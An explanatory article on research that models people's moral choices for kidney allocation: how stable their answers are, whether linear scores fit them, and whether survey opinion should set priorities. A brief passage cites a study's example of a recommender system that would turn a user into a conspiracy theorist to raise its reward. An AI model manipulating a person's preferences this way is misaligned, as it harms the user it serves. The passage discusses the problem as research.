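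The researchers then tested how well programs could predict each person's choices. They split the participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the agreement between models of their separate sessions. Neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people in the lower half on both measures than for people in the upper half on both. The gap was five points for GPT-2, an early language model that the team trained on everyone's pooled answers, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

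Some of that error is unavoidable. If a person strays from their usual answer to a question one time in five, a program that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong one time in five. No program can do better without information about what made the person answer differently.

### Close calls, simpler rules and noise

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the three hard pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for instance an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. The amount of information doesn't explain the changes either. One easy pair differed in all five features, as the hard pairs did, but people's answers to it were 99% stable.

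The best-supported explanation for changed answers is that people waver on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then added up the weights to give each patient a total. On the hard pairs, people's answers were less stable when the two totals were close (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability). This test was partly circular, because the estimates used answers to the repeated pairs, and wavering on a pair would tend to bring its totals together. Keswani and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that didn't repeat, and found the same link.

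They also found that people changed over time in different ways:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of separate sessions | People | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with a fairly simple rule and relied more and more on one feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with a more complex rule and simplified it |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way |
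| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many features and kept changing their importance |

The evidence for the last pattern is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues report a strong correlation between the session number and their measure of how far a person's weights had moved, but that measure is a running total, so it can only go up. Better evidence of real change comes from the least stable group, where the errors of models from earlier sessions grew as people answered more questions. If people merely wavered around a fixed rule, a model from the first session should predict the last session as well as it predicts the second. The growth in errors was statistically significant for models from the first, third and fourth sessions, and fell just short of significance for the second.

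The table also shows why stability is a poor test of whose judgment to trust. The people whose answers were most stable tended to use the simplest rules, and someone who looks only at age will rarely contradict themselves. If an exchange used only the judgments of stable participants, it would favor people who consider one or two facts over people who try to consider everything.

Close calls are the least reliable questions but also the most informative, because they show where a person's preference tips from one patient to the other. This complicates efforts to shorten the survey. Some researchers use active learning, in which a program picks each new question based on earlier answers, often choosing close calls. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this on simulated people in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. When noise affected only the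 final answer, and so mattered mainly in close calls, the better of two active methods still learned faster than asking random questions. When a person's weights varied from question to question, that advantage mostly disappeared. If a person changed their mind after 20 or 30 questions and the patients had ten features, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they relied on answers the person would no longer give.

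### Telling people what they value

Answers can also shift for reasons that have nothing to do with the patients. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) told people that an AI had assessed their values and found they cared more about patients' life expectancy, or more about patients' number of dependents. The researchers actually used no AI and assigned these messages at random. The messages described the participants and gave no advice about which patient to choose.

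Participants then chose between patients with a longer life expectancy and patients with more dependents. The table shows how often, on average, they favoured life expectancy:

| Message | Second study (322 people) | Third study (369 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI says you favour life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| AI says you favour dependents | 40% | 42% |
| Psychologists say you favour life expectancy | not tested | 60% |
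| Psychologists say you favour dependents | not tested | 42% |

The 11-point shift in the second study fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the five-point shift in the third fell well short (p = 0.15). Only the message from "expert psychologists" about life expectancy had a clear effect, and the word "expert" may have helped. So these experiments give weak evidence that an AI label sways people and no evidence that it sways them more than a human label. Because the label came with no argument, it was also a milder influence than a chatbot that can argue.

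In Chan and colleagues' first study, 91 people judged the same ten pairs before and after reading the message, which had no detectable effect. Participants may already have settled on a rule before they read it. That study also used simpler patient descriptions and a more weakly worded message, so it doesn't establish that practice protects people from influence. But if practice does protect them, influence would be strongest in people who are new to a question, as most people who take a survey on kidney allocation are. The Duke group's later plans for moral aids raise the same concern, since showing people a model of their own values could influence what they think they value.

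### Which change of mind should count?

Suppose someone counts heavy drinking against patients on Monday but not on Friday. A system should probably follow Friday's answers if the person spent the week thinking about addiction, but it should ignore them if the person was tired on Friday and stopped reading the information about drinking. Keswani and colleagues conclude that looking only at people's choices is often not enough to distinguish such cases.

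People's choices can help distinguish wavering from a lasting change in how they decide. Wavering goes back and forth, while a lasting change makes models based on earlier answers steadily worse at predicting later ones. But a lasting change isn't always an improvement. The participants who came to rely on one feature may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have found a quicker way to get through 60 questions.

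Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences a machine should serve. They found a flaw in each:

| Preferences the machine serves | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It may pay to make the person easier to please |
| Those the person ends up with | Almost any influence is acceptable if the person approves afterwards |
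| Those the person starts with | The person can't grow, and may end up miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the machine | The machine can't help the person improve on them |
| Those of each moment, provided the machine doesn't alter them | The machine may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those of the present moment, ignoring the future | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
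| One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to judge |
| All of them, acting only if none would prefer inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Their main example is a system that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes conspiracy content now, so showing it to him scores -100 points by his present preferences. Once he has changed, each further showing scores 100 points by his new ones. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

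An exchange that uses a finished survey has nothing to gain from influencing anybody, so it avoids Bob's problem. It still has to choose between early and late answers, and the cautious last rule in the table helps little. If a person wants the kidney to go to patient A on Monday and to patient B on Friday, no choice is acceptable on both days, and the exchange would have to use the arbitrary tie-break that the scores were supposed to replace.

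Statistical remedies work only if the researcher already knows why a person's answers changed. Averaging all the answers is reasonable when the person wavers at random, but it still counts views they have abandoned for good. Giving more weight to recent answers reduces that problem, but it also gives more weight to answers affected by fatigue. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, tried something simpler on data from the Duke surveys and gave their prediction programs a measure of each participant's stability. Accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.2 percentage points, which isn't surprising, since knowing that someone wavers doesn't show which answer they will give next.

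Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system in which a person comments on examples of a machine's behaviour. A language model then guesses which features the person relied on, suggests others, and prompts the person to explain why they do or don't matter. A second model uses the conversation to predict the person's judgments. In two studies with 30 people in total, one on respectful behaviour and one on self-driving car dilemmas, its predictions were 9 to 12% more accurate than those of a similar system without the reflective dialogue.

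This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle which change to follow. Participants judged the test cases right after the conversation, so the studies don't show whether their views lasted. The dialogue also gave the program more information about each person, which could explain the gain even if nobody's thinking had improved. And a language model that suggests new considerations may influence people who haven't made up their minds.

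Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging a change partly by whether the person endorses it on reflection. This would work well for the tired participant, who might disown Friday's answers on Monday morning, but badly for Bob, who would happily endorse his conversion. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want changes to be based on sound evidence and free of manipulation, but then somebody other than Bob has to decide what counts as sound evidence. They also point out that questions help to form preferences, so people may have no opinion that is independent of the survey's questions.

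A more modest test would be to show people their own conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out such inconsistencies, but both stability studies disguised the repeated pairs. The participants also had no option to flip a coin. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have considered two patients equal all along and picked one or the other because they had to. Those people would not have changed their minds, and a lottery between the two patients would reflect their view better than either of their answers.

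## Does a weighted score describe how people actually decide?

Programs that predict moral choices often give each patient a linear score. They multiply each of the patient's features by a fixed weight and add up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

The patient with the higher score gets the kidney. Under this formula, each feature adds to the score in proportion to its amount, so a third dependent adds as much as the first. A feature's weight doesn't depend on the patient's other features, and a large enough advantage in one feature can always offset a disadvantage in another.

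The kidney study couldn't test whether an attribute's effect is proportional to its value, because each attribute had only two values and a straight line fits any two points. Its simulations used a separate score for each profile, but a survey with many attributes would need a formula like the weighted score.

### Thinking aloud

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, the Duke group interviewed 20 American adults online between January and July 2024. They came from the general public, but 13 were women and only four were men, and on average they were liberal. Each imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing rules for kidney allocation, said which features should count, and then talked through three choices between two patients. The interviewer created the first pair during the conversation by setting two features the participant had called relevant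 against each other. The other two pairs came from the group's stability study, in which many people had changed their answers to them. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of these pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

When the researchers could follow a participant's reasoning, the participant usually began by dropping features. Participants ignored features they thought irrelevant, such as the hours a patient could work after the transplant. Some ignored small differences, including one who disregarded a two-year gap in waiting time and went by life expectancy. Others stopped counting a feature once both patients had passed some threshold. A participant who saw little difference between one dependent and two explained that "the fact that there are dependents, I see maybe as more binary".

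Participants then ranked the features that were left. In hard cases, some chose the patient who did better on the most important feature, while others gave each patient points. One participant gave patient A three points, for dependents, years of life and a normal weight, and patient B two, for working hours and time on the waiting list.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules, in which equal steps in a feature don't count equally. Some of the thresholds may have come from the interview. The interviewer told everyone that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and several participants then treated waiting time as important only in that range.

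Four participants changed their minds while talking, and six lacked confidence in their judgments. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) searched the same transcripts for signs of indecision and found at least one sign in 18 of the 20. They counted hedging and self-correction, which are common when people think aloud, so this figure probably overstates how many people were torn. Eight people showed such signs on at least two of the three pairs.

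Thirteen participants thought AI could help allocate kidneys, for instance by screening patients or being impartial. One liked the idea that a computer could do the calculation and spare people the guilt. But 17 wanted caution and strong human oversight, and some feared that a machine would lack empathy.

### Which habits break the formula?

The interviewers concluded that linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions. But some of what participants told them fits a linear score quite well. For example, a score can reproduce a strict ranking of three yes-or-no features if their weights are 4, 2 and 1, because each weight is larger than the sum of those below it. One participant reported giving more weight to waiting time in the third pair because the patients were more alike in other ways. A fixed weight would have the same effect, since waiting time has more influence on the choice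 when other differences are smaller.

The participants also rated five descriptions of how they might have decided, including gut feeling and if-then rules. Most chose "priority weights" as the best match, although they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. This is weak evidence for linear scores, because many participants confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

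Thresholds are harder to fit. Imagine someone who gives a patient one point for every year of life the transplant would add, plus 15 points if the patient has any dependents, however many. Patients can gain 10, 20 or 30 years and have up to two dependents. A linear score must give every dependent the same number of points. The closest match to this person's choices comes from a number between 5 and 10, such as 8:

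| Dependents | Person's points for a gain of 10, 20 or 30 years | Linear score for the same gains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20, 30 |
| One | 25, 35, 45 | 18, 28, 38 |
| Two | 25, 35, 45 | 26, 36, 46 |

These nine kinds of patient form 36 pairs. The person has a preference in 33 of them, and the linear score matches 31 of those preferences, or 94%. In the other two, the person would choose a patient with one dependent over a patient who has none but would gain ten more years, while the score ranks the patient with none higher. The score undervalues the first dependent because it must divide the value of having two dependents equally between them. An exchange that used this score would go against the person's view every time such a pair came up. In the remaining three pairs, the patients differ only in whether they have one dependent or two. The person would be content with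 a coin flip, but the score always ranks the patient with two higher.

People who ignore small differences can make choices that no score of any kind can reproduce. Suppose someone chooses the patient who would gain more years of life, but ignores gaps of less than five years and then chooses whoever has waited longer. Patient A would gain 20 years and has waited one year, B would gain 17 and has waited three, and C would gain 14 and has waited five. This person chooses B over A and C over B, but A over C, because six years is too large a gap to ignore. A score can't reproduce all three choices because it puts the patients in a single order.

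The philosopher Shelly Kagan raised a related doubt in his 1988 article "The Additive Fallacy", which Keswani and colleagues cite in their 2024 paper on adaptive surveys. Kagan argues that the moral status of an act isn't always a sum of separate contributions, and that how much one feature matters can depend on the others.

### Scores that can bend

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, replaced the fixed weights with curves. Their model first converts each feature into points and then compares the totals:

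P(A over B) = σ(Σᵢ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values for feature i, and hᵢ is a curve the program learns from one person's answers. The curve may rise or fall but not both. A straight line gives the ordinary linear score, a sudden jump gives a threshold, and a curve that flattens makes each further step count for less. One feature can also change the curves for the others, so years of life might matter more for patients without dependents.

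Cousins and colleagues derive this form from conditions on how a person chooses. The order in which the patients appear should make no difference. The comparison of A with C should follow from the comparisons of A with B and B with C, which rules out the circular preferences described above. Unless one feature is allowed to affect the others, the effect of changing two features should follow from the effect of changing each. Cousins and colleagues accept that people sometimes break such conditions, and say that theirs describe how a person would ideally decide.

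They tested the model on 15 people from the first stability study and 40 from the second, with more than 300 answers per person on average. They also simulated five people who followed rules taken from the interviews. For each person, they trained the programs on 70% of the answers and tested them on the rest:

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 90% | 89% | 85% |
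| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Model with curves | 90% | 90% | 89% |

For real people, the curves added a point at most, which is small compared with the spread of five or six points around each average. The test may have left little room for the curves to help. In the first study, each feature had only three values, so a curve could depart from a straight line only at the middle one. The researchers also removed the repeated pairs, including the hard ones, and tested on random pairs. The four-point gain came from the simulated people, whose rules included thresholds and other shortcuts that a linear score can't reproduce exactly.

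The curves may still be useful for showing how someone decides. One simulated person gave a point to any patient with dependents and another to any patient who had waited more than six years, and the program's curves showed both jumps in the score. For one real participant, the curves suggested that the first dependent counted far more than the second, and that years of life mattered only when the patient had no dependents. The model correctly predicted 78% of this person's choices, compared with 76% for a linear score, which only slightly supports the more detailed account. Cousins and colleagues didn't check that account with the participant, and they say their approach still needs testing with users.

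### Choosing the questions

The choice of formula also affects adaptive surveys, which base each question on earlier answers. Besides simulating the noise and changes of mind described earlier, Keswani and colleagues simulated people who didn't decide by a linear score. Some followed short decision trees, with tests such as whether a patient is over 50. A program then tried to fit a linear score to their answers, using between 5 and 50 questions. One adaptive method asked about the pair of patients between which the current model was most evenly split, and the other asked about the pair for which the answer was expected to be most informative.

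When patients had few features, both methods predicted the tree-followers' choices about as well as random questions did, or worse. With many features, the second method was slightly better after 30 questions. The advantage of adaptive questions also shrank when features interacted heavily or when people relied on many facts the program didn't have. All these results come from simulations, so they don't show how large the effect would be for real people.

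The person with the 15-point threshold shows how an adaptive survey can miss evidence that the linear formula doesn't fit. Suppose that person has chosen a patient with two dependents and 10 years to gain over a patient with no dependents and 20 years to gain, but not over one with no dependents and 30 years to gain. If the linear formula is right, each dependent must be worth between 5 and 10 years, so a patient with one dependent and 10 years to gain should lose to a patient with none and 20. An adaptive program would therefore skip that question, although it is one of the two pairs the score gets wrong. Random questions would eventually include it and give researchers a chance to notice the misfit.

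Adaptive questions can save a lot of effort when the formula does fit. In simulations with linear preferences over six goals, Zilberstein and colleagues found that their adaptive method usually needed fewer than 50 answers to determine the weights, while random questions hadn't determined them after 250. The 26 participants in their heart transplant study needed between 17 and 74. Flanigan and Si found that letting simulated people report indecision helped further. In one setting, about 25 questions with that option gave more accurate weights than 100 forced choices. But their simulated people also had linear preferences and always reported indecision honestly.

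### Do the reasons matter if the predictions are right?

Cousins and colleagues think that accurate prediction may be enough for uses such as online recommendations, but not for allocating kidneys. Kidney allocation has no agreed right answers to check a model against, so people can judge the model only by understanding how it decides. People also expect a machine that makes moral decisions to justify them much as a person would. One interviewee worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might rank the priorities differently. On this view, being easy to read doesn't make a linear score good enough, because the score may clearly describe reasoning that nobody used.

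Getting the rule right also matters for cases outside the survey. In the threshold example, suppose one patient has five dependents and would gain 10 years, while another has one dependent and would gain 30. The person would give them 25 and 45 points, but their linear scores would be 50 and 38, which would favor the patient who would gain 20 fewer years.

High average accuracy can hide errors of this kind. Flanigan and Si simulated people who, when torn, went by the feature they cared about most. A program that took those answers at face value lost only 1.1% of the value at stake in a typical decision, but in the worst case it lost 17% of the maximum that could be at stake.

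There is also a good case for using a weighted score, because an exchange can make good decisions without copying anyone's train of thought. Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models 13 participants' answers and written explanations to test whether the explanations improved predictions. The best language model correctly predicted 79.2% of further choices, and the linear score 82.3%. With ten test questions per person, the gap is only four answers out of 130, so it doesn't show that the linear score is better, but the explanations gave no visible advantage. However, participants compared outcomes for a whole transplant system, and people may be more willing to trade those off in proportion than the features of individual patients.

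The interviewers also acknowledge that the reasons people give may not be the ones that moved them. Many shortcuts save effort, which a computer doesn't need to do. Someone who ignores a two-year difference in waiting time to keep a choice manageable might be glad for a program to count it. But the participant who considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, had a moral reason, namely that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. A program should probably respect that threshold but not necessarily the shortcut. A moral threshold and a shortcut could produce the same choices, so researchers would have to ask people which of their rules they stand by.

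Even perfect predictions can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose someone wants an exchange to divide kidneys almost evenly between younger and older patients, with slightly more for the young. If a survey presents one kidney at a time, without showing where the others go, this person may pick the younger patient every time. A model that always favours the young would then predict every answer correctly, but an exchange that followed it would give older patients no kidneys. Flanigan and Si prove that this can happen in an abstract version of the example. Replacing a linear score with curves or thresholds wouldn't help, because the person cares about the overall division and the survey covers only single cases. Flanigan and Si suggest that researchers first ask people to describe in words how the system should behave, then use comparisons to learn how much each aim matters. They have not yet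 tried this with real participants, and somebody would still have to translate the descriptions into mathematics.

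## Should surveyed opinion help decide who gets a kidney?

Even if a model predicted everyone's choices perfectly, an exchange would still need a reason to act on them. Respondents to the Duke survey mostly favoured younger patients over older ones and light drinkers over heavy drinkers. Some critics doubt that popularity makes such preferences fair. Others think age and drinking shouldn't count at all, no matter who decides.

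### From what people prefer to what is fair

In *Preferences as fairness judgments*, Rogowski and John (2024) examine how health economists use surveys to help decide which treatments public insurers should pay for. They note that a popular judgment can still be unjustified, for instance if it discriminates unfairly against people with disabilities. Researchers may be able to use a survey to predict what people will choose next, but to conclude what an insurer ought to do, they also need a moral premise, such as that public programmes should satisfy as many preferences as possible.

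Rogowski and John think this premise is weak because some preferences are hostile to other people, and an average can describe a view that no respondent holds. They also draw on the philosopher Andrea Klonschinski, who thinks it is a mistake to treat society like one person choosing what is best for themselves. A patient who loses a tie-break gets nothing from the satisfaction of the people whose preferences prevailed.

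The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques made a related objection to the Moral Machine in 2019. She argued that a program applies a policy to every case of a certain kind, so a preference that looks harmless in one imagined case may burden a whole group. Respondents in the kidney study never saw how much their choices would lower some patients' chances, and some might have objected if they had.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, philosophers in the Duke group, argue that the public may notice valid moral concerns that experts miss, though they don't claim that public opinion makes a policy right. They add that the public pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented, and that people may be less willing to support a hospital that ignores them.

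The first argument treats opinions as evidence, so it is only as strong as the thinking behind them. The argument about payment holds even when the public is mistaken, but it supports only a right to be heard, not to decide. That right belongs to the public as a whole, and 289 Mechanical Turk workers can't exercise it for everyone.

Schaich Borg went further in an interview published by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. She said the team had asked people whether exchanges should consider more than medical and practical facts, and they had said yes. She considered this an empirical question, not a normative one, and saw the remaining task as working out how to do what people wanted. She did not defend the premise that Rogowski and John say needs defending.

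### Who should set the priorities?

People who answer surveys about health often lack the knowledge they need. Rogowski and John note that people struggle with small probabilities and misjudge how well they would adapt to a disability. People who have long gone without care may stop expecting it. Patients facing a real decision, such as whether to have an operation, usually ask for advice and often change their minds. The Duke respondents chose quickly and without advice.

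The respondents also had no personal stake in the outcome. That can be an advantage, because a 70-year-old on dialysis knows far more about kidney failure than most respondents but has an obvious reason to want age ignored. Their lack of a mandate is harder to excuse, since nobody had appointed them to make policy and patients could not question or replace them.

The researchers accept most of this. In The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?*, Dickerson said he didn't think any of them wanted to crowdsource organ allocation fully. In the foundation's interviews, Sinnott-Armstrong called the program "nowhere near ready for real practice", although he expected kidney exchanges to be among the first users of such systems.

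Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's main defence is that people already make these choices, often badly. They describe a surgeon whose staff woke him at 3 a.m. and told him to choose which of his patients would get a kidney. He had only a few minutes, which was too little time to read their charts, and he presumably liked some of them more than others. Hospital ethics committees have more time, but they may still skim the files, listen to some members more than others, or fall into groupthink.

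Sinnott-Armstrong has served on such committees and says that members can reach a consensus and still not know whether they were right. He imagines one with ten cases and an hour to discuss them. A program trained on the members' past judgments predicts their decision on each case, and they spend the hour on the two cases where their judgment differs from its prediction. If they conclude that the program was wrong, it learns from the correction.

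This is a reasonable use of a moral model, but the kidney study put fixed weights into matching software, which surgeons don't consult for advice in the middle of the night. American rules also don't leave the choice of patient to the surgeon. In a letter about kidney policy, HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that oversees the transplant network, cites rules under which organs are offered to individual patients in order of priority.

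However, hospitals and the organisations that recover organs often depart from that order. According to minutes published by OPTN (2025), an HRSA official told patient representatives that compliance with the kidney rules fell from 95% to about 75–80% after a major change in policy. So individual discretion still matters a lot for kidneys from deceased donors, but tie-breaking weights in an exchange wouldn't affect it.

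In a kidney exchange, the fair comparison is between the Duke method and the committee that writes the points table. The Duke method has one clear advantage, which is that anyone can trace a score back to the survey answers, whereas the committee's 2015 proposal gave little reason for the size of most entries. But unlike a finished survey, the committee had to publish its plans and invite comments, and its members could explain themselves and change their minds.

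Rogowski and John suggest combining group discussion with a survey. Elected policymakers, insurers, patients, doctors, members of the public and outside experts would first meet to agree on what should count and how much. A population survey would then test whether a set share of the public, perhaps two thirds, held similar views. If it did not, the group would have to justify its result. The survey is a safeguard because one confident speaker can sway a small group.

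Rogowski and John haven't tried this, and relying on agreement has its own problem, since people in a weak position may agree to a bad deal because the alternative is worse. Still, a survey like Duke's seems better suited to checking a committee than to setting the weights.

### Seattle and social worth

Ordinary citizens have chosen kidney patients for treatment before. In 1960 the physician Belding Scribner developed a tube that doctors could leave in a patient's arm, which made long-term dialysis possible. A dialysis centre opened in Seattle in 1962 with far fewer places than patients. Doctors first ruled out people they considered medically unsuitable. A committee of seven then decided who among the rest would get treatment and who would probably die. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a labour leader, a state official and a surgeon.

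The journalist Shana Alexander described their work in *Life* magazine that November. The members weighed age, sex, marital status, dependents, income, education, occupation, emotional stability, and past and potential achievements. Critics thought the members were rewarding people who lived like themselves. In 1968 the psychiatrist David Sanders and the law professor Jesse Dukeminier remarked that the Pacific Northwest was a bad place for a Henry David Thoreau with failing kidneys.

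In 1972 Congress removed most of the need for such choices by extending Medicare, the public insurance programme, to nearly everyone with kidney failure. The extra money paid for more dialysis machines, but money can't end the shortage of kidneys in the same way.

The first Duke survey produced a list much like the Seattle committee's, including dependents, criminal record, contribution to society and attitude. The team left these out of the scores because fewer people had mentioned them. It had no rule against judging social worth, so a lower cut-off would have included several of the considerations that made the Seattle committee notorious.

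An algorithm would avoid some of the Seattle committee's faults because it would apply the same weights to every patient, and no one would benefit from reminding a committee member of a friend. But if the public's idea of a worthy patient is unfair, the algorithm would apply that unfair standard to every patient.

### Age and the law

In the foundation's interviews, Sinnott-Armstrong defends counting age. Some people object that favouring a 25-year-old over an 85-year-old makes one life worth more than another. He replies that a year of life can count the same for everyone, and the 25-year-old has more years left. He adds that the 85-year-old has already had the years the younger person hopes for.

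The argument for counting future years can conflict with the argument for giving everyone a chance at a full life. A 30-year-old with a serious illness may have fewer years ahead than a healthy 60-year-old. The first argument would then favour the 60-year-old, and the second the 30-year-old. The Duke survey can't show which argument its respondents had in mind.

Counting future years also disadvantages people whose disability shortens their life, and other disabled people too if years lived with a disability count for less. Rogowski and John report that many people would agree that preventing a disability is a benefit, yet refuse to put a lower value on saving a disabled person's life. They take this as a sign that fairness limits how far anyone may add up benefits.

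American law has already constrained the use of age. In 2011 the transplant network's kidney committee suggested a plan for kidneys from deceased donors. The best 20% would go first to the patients whom doctors expected to live longest after a transplant. For the other 80%, patients within 15 years of the donor's age would get priority. The committee wanted to avoid giving a kidney that might last decades to someone who would die long before it failed. Critics said older patients would get fewer transplants, and federal officials raised the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which restricts the use of age in programmes that receive federal money.

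The committee dropped the 15-year rule but kept the other part, which took effect in December 2014. The network estimates how long a patient will live after a transplant using a formula based on age, diabetes, time on dialysis and any earlier transplant. Age still has a large influence, but as part of a medical prediction.

The Duke scores would be harder to defend in court, because they use age directly and age has the largest effect of the three attributes. An exchange could argue that it was only breaking ties, but a patient who lost several ties for being 70 would have a plausible complaint. Points for children are easier to defend, since Congress has told the network to address children's particular needs. If the respondents favoured 30-year-olds because of the years a kidney would add, an exchange could use a survival estimate instead of age. If they thought older people had already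 had their share of life, the exchange would have to defend age itself as a reason.

### Holding the past against a patient

The survey described drinking before the diagnosis, which a patient can no longer change. Alcohol dependence is a recognised illness, so penalising patients for having five drinks a day partly penalises them for being ill. If patients with less money find it harder to get treatment for it, the penalty will also fall more heavily on them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that some people find it unfair to count alcohol abuse, and that nobody can be certain whether drinking caused a particular patient's kidney disease.

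Speaking to The Outline, Dickerson asked how bad a lifestyle choice must be to keep someone out of an exchange. He asked whether eating a single hamburger would be enough to exclude him, or ten hamburgers and four beers. He hoped surveys could help find the threshold.

Surveys could show which health behaviours most people think should lower a patient's priority, but drinking was the only one the Duke survey covered. The researchers chose it to represent all health behaviour, so someone who had eaten badly for 40 years or ignored high blood pressure would lose no priority. Treating similar patients alike would require questions about every kind of conduct that damages kidneys, as well as reliable records of each patient's past.

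The case for counting a patient's drinking depends on whether the aim is to predict how long the new kidney will last or to assign blame. If heavy drinkers' new kidneys fail sooner, doctors can estimate that risk for each patient, and someone who stopped drinking years ago may have a low estimated risk. If the aim is to assign blame, an exchange would need to know how much the drinking contributed to the disease and how free the patient was to stop, and it can't learn either from the number of drinks per day.

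### Bias that remains without race

The Duke team left race out of its survey. In one of the foundation's interviews, Sinnott-Armstrong says that a computer can't be biased if nobody enters a person's race. But he also says in that interview that if North Carolina counted criminal records against patients, it might unintentionally introduce racial bias, because Black Americans make up a large share of those convicted.

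His article with Skorburg is more careful. It warns that features such as postcodes can stand in for race or wealth, and proposes testing for this by comparing a Black patient's chance of getting a kidney with a white patient's when their other features are equal. The system can then correct for any difference.

This test can miss the problem it is meant to find. Suppose a program ignores race but favours patients without a criminal record:

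| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a criminal record | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of a kidney with a record | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of a kidney without a record | 60% | 60% |
| Overall chance of a kidney | 54% | 48% |

Two patients with the same record have the same chance of getting a kidney whichever group they belong to, so comparing patients with identical features reveals no bias. The gap between groups appears only in their overall rates. But those rates can also differ for reasons most people would accept, such as blood type, so somebody has to judge how much of the gap is unfair.

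An apparently neutral feature such as waiting time can carry bias. For years, American laboratories used a race-adjusted formula that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, so many of these patients began accruing waiting time later than they should have. A program that used waiting time but not race would have passed on that disadvantage.

The transplant network told hospitals to restore the lost waiting time, which required them to know patients' race. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* reports that the correction increased transplants for Black candidates without reducing them for other patients. But it could help only people already on the list, and getting onto the list remains difficult.

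Removing race is the right remedy when race itself distorts a formula. The network's index of donor kidney quality used to rate kidneys from Black donors as worse. The network has since refitted the index without race. According to OPTN (2025), the kidney committee was due to review the first six months of results in December 2025.

### Can researchers correct people's judgments?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a machine to predict what people would say if they were informed, thinking clearly and impartial, rather than copy whatever they actually say. They follow Thurgood Marshall, the US Supreme Court justice who argued in 1972 that most Americans knew little about the death penalty and would reject it if they knew more. Researchers tested this idea in 1976, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say the results confirmed it.

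The philosophical background is ideal observer theory, which the philosopher Roderick Firth set out in 1951. Roughly, an act is wrong if an ideal observer would disapprove of it. Some versions say that this disapproval is what makes the act wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg need only a weaker claim, that such an observer's disapproval is evidence that the act is wrong. They call their proposal "artificial improved democracy" and suggest a separate method for each kind of error:

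| Error | How researchers would detect and correct it |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | Give participants different amounts of information, measure how their choices change, and predict what fully informed people would choose |
| Confusion | Describe patients by three, six or nine features, and look for features that affect choices only when there is a lot to read |
| Bias | Leave out features that people say should not count, then adjust for features that stand in for them |

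They say they haven't tested all of these methods. The only correction the kidney study made was to leave out attributes that people rejected, so a defence of corrected judgments doesn't yet apply to its scores.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call something an error only if the people who make it would agree that it is one, because they want to avoid taking sides between moral theories. If someone changes her answer after learning a new fact, her first answer counts as an error only if she also considers the fact relevant. In the interviews, Sinnott-Armstrong defines bias as relying on factors that you yourself think you shouldn't rely on.

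Rogowski and John doubt that anyone can "launder" preferences in this way without making difficult value judgments. They also think that measuring what people would want in circumstances that don't exist would be hard and would cost much more than an ordinary survey.

Even correcting ignorance, which looks like the easiest error to fix, requires someone to choose which facts people see. Suppose one group reads about how well 70-year-olds do after a transplant, and another reads about how many more years a 30-year-old could gain. Both accounts may be true and relevant, yet they could push the groups in opposite directions. Giving everyone both accounts would help, but other facts would still be left out, and order and emphasis can matter too.

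Confusion is harder to identify because, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit, it may be difficult to distinguish from a reasonable view that one feature matters more when another is present. In their example, having many children might count in a patient's favour, but not if the patient has a conviction for child abuse, so a person who changes their answer on learning of the conviction isn't confused.

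The way researchers ask a question can also reverse the answer. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes research in which people prefer one option when asked one way and the other when asked in an equivalent way. Someone might choose patient A when the two appear side by side but rate patient B higher when each appears alone. At least one answer must be wrong, but the reversal doesn't show which. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose predicting what people would say after seeing a case presented in more than one way, which works only if people then settle on an answer.

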